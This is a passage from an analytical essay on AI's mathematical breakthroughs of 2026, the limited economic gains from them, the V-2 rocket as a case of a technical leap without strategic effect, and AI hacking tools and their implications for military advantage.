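The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. It says that all its zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. This matters because it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

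Alpöge contributed a good deal. He had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that after that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers about six weeks, starting with a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. He released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it. We can't tell whether Claude would have found the proof with a less expert partner.

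The other two results concern linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under fixed limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make from its stock of materials. The limits define a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape that usually has far more than three dimensions, and at least one of its corners is always a best plan. The simplex method, a standard way to find such a corner, moves along the edges from one corner to the next.

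In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that the shortest path along the edges between any two corners of a convex, flat-sided shape never has more edges than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, so the limit is three edges, which is the distance between opposite corners. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a shape that exceeded the limit by about 5 percent. The *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, that the distance is always below some polynomial in the same two numbers, remained open. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof, which constructs shapes with corners much farther apart than any such polynomial allows.

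The same day, it published a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming. Earlier efficient algorithms could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The new algorithm's maximum number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

Both problems were famous before AI solved them. In February 2026, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) called the polynomial Hirsch conjecture the central open problem in its area. The algorithm solves the ninth problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list for the 21st century. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two nonzero entries* (2024) had already solved a special case of it.

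Between 2009 and 2021, mathematicians ran 16 Polymath projects, in which anyone could join an online group working on an open problem. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading two of them, one on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and one on the sunflower conjecture, about patterns in collections of sets, in 2015 and 2016. Neither group solved its problem. OpenAI later published solutions to both problems on the same day.

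It's less clear how much people guided these results. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it asked the model to do, how much computing it used or how far researchers steered the work. For the October results, OpenAI said that a single AI agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). People still chose the problems, which was the first ability on Shockley's list.

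These results support the second step of the claim, that breakthroughs keep benefiting from more ability. They give less support to the third, that one organisation has gathered the necessary talent. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in September. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a rival proof, announced a stronger result in November. People at or working with two competing companies had therefore solved the same problem within about two months.

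### What happened to the economy

Noah Smith writes on Noahpinion that data centre construction is booming but that how people live and work has changed little. He finds that AI has not significantly disrupted employment and that productivity growth has been decent but not amazing. He notes that AI began to threaten mathematicians' work before truck drivers', and that long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago. He quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks superintelligence has already arrived and "turned out to be kind of incremental".

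National productivity is a crude measure of AI's effect, because everything else that changes the economy affects it too. Decent productivity growth could include a large contribution from AI or none.

Companies also couldn't use the best systems. OpenAI had not released the model behind its October results, so the comparison is partly between an unreleased model and the less capable AI that companies could buy.

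Even the best mathematics would not have shown up in these statistics. Huiberts argues in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the Hirsch result has limited practical relevance. The smallest shape in the construction has around 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to an AI she consulted. Practical versions of the simplex method also don't move from corner to corner as the theory assumes. They use tricks such as slightly shifting the limits, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that this kind of method runs in polynomial time. Mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so a proof changes little outside mathematics unless its methods turn out to be useful elsewhere.

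So we should expect a year of great discoveries like these to bring only small economic gains, whatever the marginal returns to intelligence. The economic figures would support the claim only if they showed that more ability adds little to everyday work even where people use it. There are at least three other explanations for these figures.

### Answers that a computer can check

Mukunda points out that mathematics, programming and weather forecasting, the fields he thinks AI has changed, have plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Writing lacks these, and so does curing cancer, where living things take years to respond to a treatment.

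The Riemann proof is an extreme example of how fast checking can be. Instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct a day later. Nobody had to read all the code. Experts had already vetted the short formal statement of the hypothesis from a public code library, so volunteers confirmed that Alpöge's code compiled and proved exactly that statement. They then ran the proof through several independent checking programs, two of which come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false argument.

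To see how much this matters, consider what would have happened without it. In his own check, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 1,484,729 separate definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. Suppose that each had a one in a million chance of containing an error, which is far better than any person manages. The chance that all of them were right would be

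(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,484,729 ≈ 0.23.

A proof therefore also has many steps that must all be correct. AI could complete this one because a program could identify each faulty step for Claude or Alpöge to fix. Most office work has no comparable check. A computer can't certify a sales strategy in a day, and the people who could judge it may disagree.

The claim does not explain some of AI's results, which depend more on whether somebody can check the answer quickly than on whether the work is routine. Most programming is routine, yet Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code its engineers merge, though the gain in useful output could be much smaller. AI has also made a leap in weather forecasting, which forecasters do every day. It has made no comparable leap toward curing cancer, which would be a breakthrough.

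Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, drew a similar conclusion from the Riemann proof. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams says the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields, in which case an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible because a wedding plan is hard to test before the wedding.

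### One success in many attempts

A second explanation is that a researcher can fail many times and needs to succeed only once, while someone who processes payments or drives a lorry has to get it right every time.

Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem at each attempt, and a checker recognises the right answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

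1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

Now suppose the same AI does a routine job with 100 steps and gets each step right 99 percent of the time. The chance that it completes the whole job without an error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The AI is right 99 percent of the time in the clerical work and 5 percent of the time in the research, but it succeeds far more often at the research. Someone who saw only the final results might conclude that it had great talent for research and little for clerical work.

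OpenAI's October results show something like strategic breakthroughs. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63 percent of these 372 problems fully solved and another 27 percent solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems tried.

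They estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failures cost about the same, a full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000 including the failures, less than many mathematicians earn in two months. A company that loses money on every mistake could not use a worker who failed 94 percent of the time, but a mathematician with a checker can discard the failures.

These are also unusually good data for testing whether talent produces breakthroughs, because we know roughly how many attempts failed, whereas for the wartime projects we know mostly about the successes. The Riemann hypothesis has a similar advantage. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people had named it as a sign of dangerously advanced AI before AI solved it, so it wasn't chosen with hindsight.

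But the 99.4 percent in the example holds only if the attempts are independent, and repeated attempts by one model often fail for the same reason. A model with a 10 percent chance per attempt on half of all problems and no chance on the rest also has an average success rate of 5 percent, but after 100 attempts at each problem it will have solved only about half of them. OpenAI's 6 percent is also an average over different problems, so we can't use it as the chance of solving any particular one on a second try.

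The October results were checked less completely than the Riemann proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, only 42 percent had a full Lean certificate, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Those are few known faults for so many papers, but *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats the company's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs might have problems, and finding them takes experts' time.

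The use of many attempts, each checked by a computer, may also explain why some predictions about AI were wrong. *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in a journal of business strategy, predicted nearly the opposite of the claim. It describes language models as machines that reproduce the most common patterns in their training text, and so would be excellent at summaries and routine analysis but incapable of breakthroughs. The mathematical results of 2026 proved the prediction about breakthroughs wrong, at least for science that a computer can check. Even if a model proposes the right unusual idea only once in 100 attempts on average, there is a 63 percent chance that 100 independent attempts will include it and the checker will find it.

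There is less evidence here on how reliable AI is at easy tasks. *Mean Articulation Machines* describes language models that summarise a business framework well but fail a child's letter-shifting game.

But the research it cites for this dates from 2023, and models have improved greatly since. The claim that unreliability explains the small economic gains of 2026 therefore rests more on arithmetic than on measurement.

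The two explanations so far are closely related, because having a person review each step can make routine work more reliable. If the reviewer catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the AI in the example goes from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability per step, and its chance of completing all 100 steps correctly rises from 37 to 90 percent. But the reviewer has to look at every step, which may take nearly as long as doing the work. A Lean checker can check every step of a proof with almost no human effort.

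### Slow adoption

The third explanation is that companies are slow to adopt any new technology, however capable it is. Smith quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who finds the world "weirdly unchanged" and blames governance and other frictions. Mukunda cites Anthropic researchers' point that speeding up one part of a process tends to move the bottleneck rather than remove it.

A useful tool can have little effect on the whole economy. Suppose, for example, that AI saves 30 percent of the time spent on a fifth of a company's work, which frees 6 percent of its labour. If a quarter of all workers are in companies like this, the saving is 1.5 percent of the country's labour. If that saving built up over three years, it would raise productivity growth by about half a percentage point in each of them. Economists would struggle to distinguish that increase from the normal ups and downs in productivity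 growth.

Adoption can be slow even at companies that have AI, because many may have given staff a chatbot without changing how they work. Similarly, No. 502 Squadron already had capable mechanics, but it flew far more only after the scientists rearranged its schedule.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If adoption is the bottleneck, gains in ordinary work should spread even without better models. If checking is the bottleneck, gains should appear first in jobs where software or measurement can catch mistakes. The claim implies that more capable models would add little to routine work even after companies had adopted them fully. National productivity figures can't show which prediction is right, because they don't separate companies that use AI heavily from those that barely use it. The best evidence so far comes from programming, and it fits the checking explanation better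 than the claim.

### Does ability itself level off?

Some researchers think intelligence has a ceiling and that people are already near it in many tasks. In posts from March 2026 that Smith quotes, François Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than a number that can rise forever, like height. He compares it to the roundness of a ball. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further polishing makes little difference.

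If Chollet is right, how much a machine can gain depends on how close people already are to the bound. Someone who, like the filing clerk, gets 90 percent of what is possible from the available information could improve by at most 11 percent. Someone who gets 20 percent could improve fivefold. Chollet accepts that individual people fall short of the bound and that machines will have faster processing and better memory, but he thinks people can get much of the same benefit from notes, computers and other tools.

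The Polymath projects are some evidence against that last point. They brought together mathematicians with computers and a shared record of everyone's ideas, and still didn't solve two problems that AI solved. The participants were volunteers who worked on each problem for a limited time, so their failure doesn't prove that people couldn't have solved them. AI's successes also don't refute the bound itself, because Claude may have succeeded through speed, breadth of knowledge and sustained checking rather than by reasoning better from the same information.

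Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", which is due to chance and which no amount of ability can remove, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections.

The arithmetic of forecasting shows what they mean. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability given and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of an event on the available information is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

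*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

where lower is better. The first term is irreducible. If a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21. An ordinary one who says 60 percent expects 0.22. Even a large improvement in judgement has little effect on the score.

But new information can change *p*. A secret poll might raise the chance from 70 to 95 percent, which would reduce the irreducible part from 0.21 to about 0.05. The limit therefore depends on the data and on how much anyone can extract from them. Chaotic systems are hard to predict, Smith explains, because a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error in the forecast.

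Mukunda lists weather forecasting among the fields that AI has changed. Chaos limits how well anyone can predict the weather, but forecasters may have been some way short of that limit before AI.

This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor on elections. Weather obeys the same physics every day and forecasters have plenty of data, while elections are few and voters can change their minds. A fair test would give people and AI the same political questions over several years. Smith had noticed AI forecasting improving about a year before Chollet's posts, but that improvement doesn't show that AI can beat the best human forecasters.

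The Riemann proof was hard to forecast, and both people and AI did badly. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035, though Mowshowitz notes that many of its users don't keep their predictions up to date. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

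Claude gave a 0.05 percent chance of a proof within a particular 40-day period and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. It later said its largest mistake was failing to consider that somebody might be asking because a proof already existed. A shrewder forecaster could have avoided that error by taking the question as a hint. This was only one forecast, though, and even when a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 10 percent chance should happen about one time in ten.

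Smith thinks machines could transform production even if Chollet is right about the ceiling. An AI can be copied as many times as there are computers to run it, but he also expects gains from two less obvious advantages. His first example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chip factories so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss could write down how to make them, because the method consists of many small tricks spread among many employees. Smith suggests that companies could record their workers with sensors and use AI to find and test improvements. This would depend more on handling huge amounts of data quickly than on being cleverer than the staff.

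The second advantage is memory. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules describing how people use language, with little success. AI then learned to write fluently from vast amounts of text. Smith thinks other parts of nature and society may follow patterns too complicated for any person to grasp but regular enough for a machine to use. He calls these "cloud laws" and mentions turbulence and economics as possible examples.

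Both ideas are still speculative. Faster thinking would soon be limited by the time tests take, since testing a new way to polish a mirror takes as long as polishing it. But the first idea resembles what Blackett's scientists did when they collected records of submarine attacks and found large gains that the crews had missed. If the first idea works, machines that need not be more intelligent than people would produce gains in everyday production, where, according to the claim, extra intelligence adds least.

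## The V-2 rocket and AI hacking tools: when an invention gives military advantage

AI's mathematical results of 2026 changed everyday work very little, but an invention can be useful in a war much sooner than in the wider economy. The last step of the claim is that a breakthrough quickly gives a strategic advantage. Germany's V-2 rocket is a strong counterexample, because it was a great technical advance that did almost nothing to help Germany. AI systems that can break into computers are a newer test, and their full effect is not yet known.

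### What the V-2 achieved and what it cost

The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. Its engine burned for about a minute, then the rocket coasted to its target like an artillery shell. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, traces the work to the early 1930s, when the German army assigned the artillery officer Walter Dornberger to rocket research. In December 1934 his team launched two rockets that climbed nearly a mile and a half. On 3 October 1942 a V-2 rose more than 50 miles, reached about 3,300 miles an hour and landed some 120 miles away. No other country was close to Germany in rocket engines, high-speed aerodynamics or gyroscopes, according to *The Military Utility of German Rocketry During World War II* (Kloeppel, 1997).

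Between September 1944 and March 1945 Germany fired about 3,200 V-2s, including 1,610 at Antwerp and 1,359 at London. They arrived faster than sound, and the Allies had no practical way to shoot them down.

The historian Michael Neufeld (2020), in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, estimates that V-2s killed slightly more than 5,000 people, or fewer than two per rocket. At least 10,000 prisoners from the Dora concentration camp died building the rockets and their underground factory near Nordhausen. In the first winter, the prisoners slept in the tunnels while blasting continued around them. Many starved or died of disease, and guards killed others. Up to 10,000 more people may have died at the programme's other sites, where nobody has counted the deaths.

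Each V-2 cost about 121,000 Reichsmarks by Kloeppel's figures. The V-1, a small pilotless jet that carried a similar warhead, cost about 5,000. An official dispatch in The London Gazette (1948) estimated that one V-2 took as much effort to build as six or seven fighter aircraft, whereas Kloeppel's totals imply about three.

Kloeppel puts the cost of both weapons at $4 billion, about twice that of the Manhattan Project. This looks too high, because the production costs he gives come to only about 950 million Reichsmarks, or less than $400 million at the official exchange rate. A more conservative estimate for both programmes is 2 billion Reichsmarks, or about $500 million. That was still a burden comparable to the Manhattan Project, because Germany's economy was much smaller than that of the United States.

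### Why it had so little effect

Each V-2 carried about a ton of explosive, so the whole campaign delivered roughly 3,200 tons in nearly seven months. In December 1943, almost 700 American bombers dropped 1,400 tons on V-1 launch sites in a single operation. Two or three such raids would have matched the total tonnage of the V-2 campaign.

A bomber can also fly more than once. If it carries two tons and has a 5 percent chance of being lost on each flight, it will fly 20 times on average and carry 40 tons in total. At a 50 percent chance of loss, it would still carry four tons on average, although few crews would survive for long. During the war, British analysts compared the V-2 with the He 111, a German bomber, and concluded that the bomber was cheaper, more accurate and able to carry more, but easier to shoot down.

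Dornberger wanted the V-2 to land within about half a mile of its target after flying 200 miles. In practice, it could reliably hit only an area about nine miles across. In March 1945 the Germans fired eleven V-2s at a bridge the Americans had captured at Remagen, and all of them missed, one by 40 miles.

The Germans also had trouble learning where their rockets landed. Few of their aircraft could get over England to take photographs, so the Germans read the death notices in London newspapers. They also relied on spies, but the British had turned those spies and could send false reports through them. Historians disagree about whether these reports made the Germans aim short.

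Each V-2 launch used about four tons of alcohol and five of liquid oxygen, and at least another two tons of oxygen evaporated. The alcohol came from potatoes, and the rockets took about a third of Germany's supply of fuel alcohol. Explosives were so scarce by the end of the war that the Germans were mixing rock salt into their munitions.

More rockets would have helped, but perhaps less than one might expect. In 1942 one of Dornberger's staff proposed firing 5,000 a year, or about 14 a day. Germany exceeded that rate, firing about 16 a day, without achieving a strategic result. The *London Gazette* dispatch points out that a much higher rate would have forced the Germans to store rockets and fuel in bulk near the launch sites, where Allied bombers could have destroyed them.

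The V-2 came too late to help Germany in the war, as people often say, but it also came too early to be a good weapon in any war. Nearly two years passed between the successful test and the first attacks, partly because warheads kept exploding early and partly because of mismanagement. By September 1944 the Allies had landed in Normandy and captured the best launch sites. Neufeld (2020), in *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”*, thinks the rocket came too early because nobody yet had the guidance systems or warheads to make it effective. He also thinks Hitler had lost the war in 1941, when Germany attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States.

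### What a nuclear warhead changed

Missiles became decisive weapons once they carried nuclear warheads, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that half of all missiles land within a distance *R* of the target, and that the misses follow a bell curve in every direction. If a warhead destroys the target from a distance *r* or less, its chance of success is

1 − 0.5^((*r*/*R*)²).

For the V-2, *R* was perhaps 4.65 miles, half the width of the area it could reliably hit. Suppose a one-ton warhead can wreck a factory from 70 yards away. A blast's radius grows with the cube root of its energy, so a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima would wreck the factory from about a mile away, and a one-megaton hydrogen bomb from about four miles.

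| Warhead | Chance with the V-2's actual accuracy | Chance with the accuracy Dornberger wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ton of explosive | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 225 |
| Atomic bomb (15,000 tons) | 3% | 93% |
| Hydrogen bomb (1 million tons) | 40% | Nearly 100% |

The distances are rough, but the differences are so large that more exact figures wouldn't change the conclusion. The rocket was nearly useless against a factory when it carried a ton of explosive, but it would have been a serious threat with a hydrogen bomb, even without better guidance. An atomic bomb would have been enough against a city.

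Nobody could have put an atomic bomb on a V-2 in 1945. The Hiroshima bomb weighed more than four times as much as the V-2's warhead, so engineers first had to build lighter bombs and larger rockets. In an interview for the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld says that the V-2 brought intercontinental missiles forward by as much as a decade. Although Germany had made the breakthrough, the United States and the Soviet Union gained from it, because they had the nuclear warheads and the help of captured German engineers.

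### The jump in AI hacking

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at attacking software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. An intruder has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks at these two skills separately.

To measure how well models exploit known flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one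 of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

The size of a discontinuity in years is a poor guide to its military importance, although it does suggest how soon rivals will catch up. AI Impacts calculated a discontinuity of 7,000 years for nuclear weapons, compared with seven months for the one in AI. Explosives had been improving so slowly that almost any jump would represent centuries of progress, whereas AI was improving so fast that seven months of progress was a lot.

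The gain in discovering flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview to check their software, the number of serious flaws reported was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so much of the increase may have come from searching harder. The security company AISLE says that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't prove that small models could have found those flaws themselves.

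The simulated networks were also easier to attack than those of a well-run company or army. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

### Rivals and defenders

At seven months ahead of the trend in April, the same level should be reached by ordinary progress around November, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using the full interval. By Epoch AI's measure, OpenAI was only about four months behind. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes that other leading AI companies have made similar announcements. A lead of several months leaves much less time to act than the four-year American lead in atomic bombs did.

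Anthropic used this time to help defenders. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the latest models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as an elite human researcher, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data that many people and other AI tools had already checked, and raised four false alarms. This result is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that repeated checking can leave little for a better model to find.

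Attackers have one advantage, because they need only one flaw that nobody has fixed. Suppose that a program has 20 serious flaws, that defenders fix 95 percent of such flaws and that attackers would find half of them. If the two sides find flaws independently, each flaw has a 2.5 percent chance of being both unfixed and known to the attackers. The chance that they can use at least one is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40.

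But if both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws. Defenders who go first may then have fixed nearly everything the attackers could find, and the chance could be far below 40 percent. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but early access helps only if they install the fixes in time, which many owners of old equipment don't do. Epoch AI expects that if everyone had access to models like Mythos, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

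### Older encryption keys

RSA is a method for encrypting messages and signing documents. It is secure because nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to split a very large number into its two prime factors. Longer numbers, measured in bits, are harder to factor. The public record for numbers from the RSA challenge had been 829 bits since 2020. It was broken twice in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit one. Both used AI agents to adapt existing software to run on graphics chips.

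The record rose from 768 bits in 2009 to 829 in 2020, or about six bits a year. At that rate it would have reached about 868 bits by September 2026, so the new record was almost five years ahead of the trend. But a trend based on two records is weak, and both depended on somebody being willing to pay for the computing. The AI agents made the work easier and used idle machines, so part of the jump may reflect how little effort people had put into the problem before.

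Weis said that organisations with large numbers of these chips can now break 1024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. By the usual formula, that takes roughly 30 times as much computing as the 896-bit record. Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by experts, also found two weaknesses in 1024-bit keys, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026). One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. These results don't threaten the 2048-bit keys that most websites use, because breaking those would take about a billion times as much computing as breaking 1024-bit keys.

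Owners of the old keys can replace them, and the public announcements gave them a reason to hurry. New keys don't protect messages that somebody recorded years ago and can now decrypt. A spy agency with the same result would have kept it secret, because a target that suspects its messages are being read can change its system. Britain lost the ability to read U-boat messages for most of 1942 after Dönitz, acting only on suspicion, added a rotor to the U-boats' Enigma machines. Public records may therefore understate what governments can do.

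### Could AI give one country a decisive advantage?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country with sole control of superintelligent AI might be able to overpower all others. They expect rivals to foresee this and sabotage any project that seems close to success, for instance by attacking its data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

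Sabotage may delay a project without stopping it. In August 1943 the RAF bombed Peenemünde, the research centre where Dornberger's team worked, and tried to kill the engineers. Many of the dead were foreign labourers. Estimates of the delay range from about a month to six months, which could still matter if the leader is only a few months ahead.

A RAND paper on American strategy also treats a decisive advantage from AI as one of five main uncertainties, according to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026). Acting alone might make sense if the United States could gain such an advantage and keep it, but if AI spreads too easily, no country could dictate terms to the rest. RAND's researchers recommend spending money now to keep several options open.

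The political scientist Alex Weisiger is more sceptical in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He argues, among other things, that sensible enemies make themselves unpredictable. Suppose an army can attack in the north or the south, and fails if the defender's reserves are there. If the defender places them by tossing a coin, the attack fails half the time, however intelligent the attacker is. An AI could do better by detecting where the reserves had gone, but that would require good sensors as well as good reasoning.

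He also doubts that intelligence can get an army through a well-prepared defence without heavy losses. Modern armies spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AI might find the route with the fewest losses, but they would still be heavy. In Ukraine, each side has responded to the other's drones with jamming and simple nets, and both lose equipment so quickly that the rate of resupply limits what they can do. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle because a country that attacked a nuclear power would have to destroy or stop nearly every warhead.

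Weisiger thinks hacking is where AI is most likely to far outperform people, but he notes that no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine. His argument relies partly on *air gaps*, which keep important computers off outside networks. These are less secure than he suggests. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium even though the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. However, that attack took years to prepare and only delayed Iran's programme.

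Weisiger's argument is strongest for AI that makes better use of familiar weapons. In 1945, however, the United States introduced the atomic bomb, which Japan could not counter, rather than finding a cleverer route through Japan's defences. Weisiger could reply that the bomb needed huge factories and that Japan was already losing. He also accepts that advanced armies would gain more against unprepared ones, as in Iraq. He and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree mainly about wars between strong countries, and about whether one country could build enough new weapons before the other responded.

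### Four conditions for a strategic leap

These cases suggest four conditions that an invention must meet to produce a strategic leap:

1. Its owner can produce enough of it to matter.
2. It fits the forces that will use it.
3. Rivals can't copy or counter it in time.
4. Its owner is willing to use it.

How many weapons are enough depends on how much each one does. It would take about 15,000 V-2s to deliver as much explosive energy as the Hiroshima bomb, and at 16 a day Germany would have needed two and a half years to fire them. The V-2 met the last two conditions, since Germany was eager to use it and the Allies couldn't stop it in flight or copy it before the war ended. Although it was years ahead, it failed as a weapon because each rocket did so little damage and the Germans couldn't aim it well or see what it had hit.

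The second condition includes training and organisation as well as equipment. Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, argue that an AI model gives a military advantage only once it is part of a system that acts on its results. Ukraine, for example, used image recognition to keep drones on target after Russian jamming cut off their operators. Expensive weapons had used the same basic technique since the 1970s, so the important change was putting it into drones cheap enough to make in large numbers. AI may also speed up work without removing the main difficulty. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, describes how planners at the American headquarters in Japan used language models to draft many competing plans quickly, while the commander still had to decide which goals mattered most.

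AI hacking tools easily meet the first condition, because their owner can run as many copies as its computers allow. They do much worse on the third, since rivals were only months behind and defenders could use the same models. Whether they fit existing forces is uncertain. Armies and spy agencies already have hackers, but breaking into a network helps in a war only if someone can use the access at the right moment.

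The United States met the fourth condition against Japan but not against the Soviet Union, which it never attacked with nuclear weapons. Anthropic, a private company, chose to give Mythos Preview to organisations that wanted to repair their software. A government that had developed the model in secret might have left the flaws unrepaired so that it could exploit them in a war.

The four conditions fit these cases partly because they were drawn from them, so other wars would be a fairer test. The American-led coalition met all four in the 1991 Gulf War and won quickly, although it owed this to existing weapons rather than a recent breakthrough.

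## What the distinction implies for forecasts of AI's effects

The four conditions help judge inventions that already exist. To forecast what AI will invent and how much it will change ordinary work, people also have to make assumptions about the marginal returns to intelligence. Several researchers have built these assumptions into models simple enough to work through by hand. Their forecasts differ enormously, mainly because their assumptions do, and nobody has measured the quantities that matter most.

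### Routine workers and geniuses

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, turn Amodei's country of geniuses into a model of who should answer which question. Each question lies at some distance *d* from what people already know. A routine worker extrapolates from the known answer, so the result gets less reliable with distance. It is worth

1 − *d*/*q*

up to the distance *q*, and nothing beyond that. A genius works out the exact answer, but the effort grows with the square of the distance, so the result is worth

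1 − *ηd*²,

where *η* measures how hard it is to create new knowledge. The table uses *q* = 0.2 and *η* = 2.

| Distance from what is known | Routine worker | Genius | Genius's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Geniuses have the largest advantage over routine workers at the edge of existing knowledge, where routine workers can no longer help and a genius's costs are still moderate. A manager with only a few geniuses should assign them to questions there rather than to those furthest from what is known.

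Agrawal and colleagues assume, without testing, that routine workers and geniuses follow different curves, so their model isn't evidence for the claim, though it resembles the claim in mathematical form. Their idea of a genius comes from a story in which von Neumann solves a puzzle by summing an infinite series in his head, where other people would need a trick. Results from the Army's signal teams, by contrast, showed that a single curve can produce a small advantage on easy tasks and a large one on hard tasks.

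Even if we accept the two curves, the gains in familiar territory aren't small. Averaged over all the questions a routine worker can answer at all, the routine worker's answer is worth 0.50 and the genius's is worth 0.97. The genius adds little only on questions very close to what is already known.

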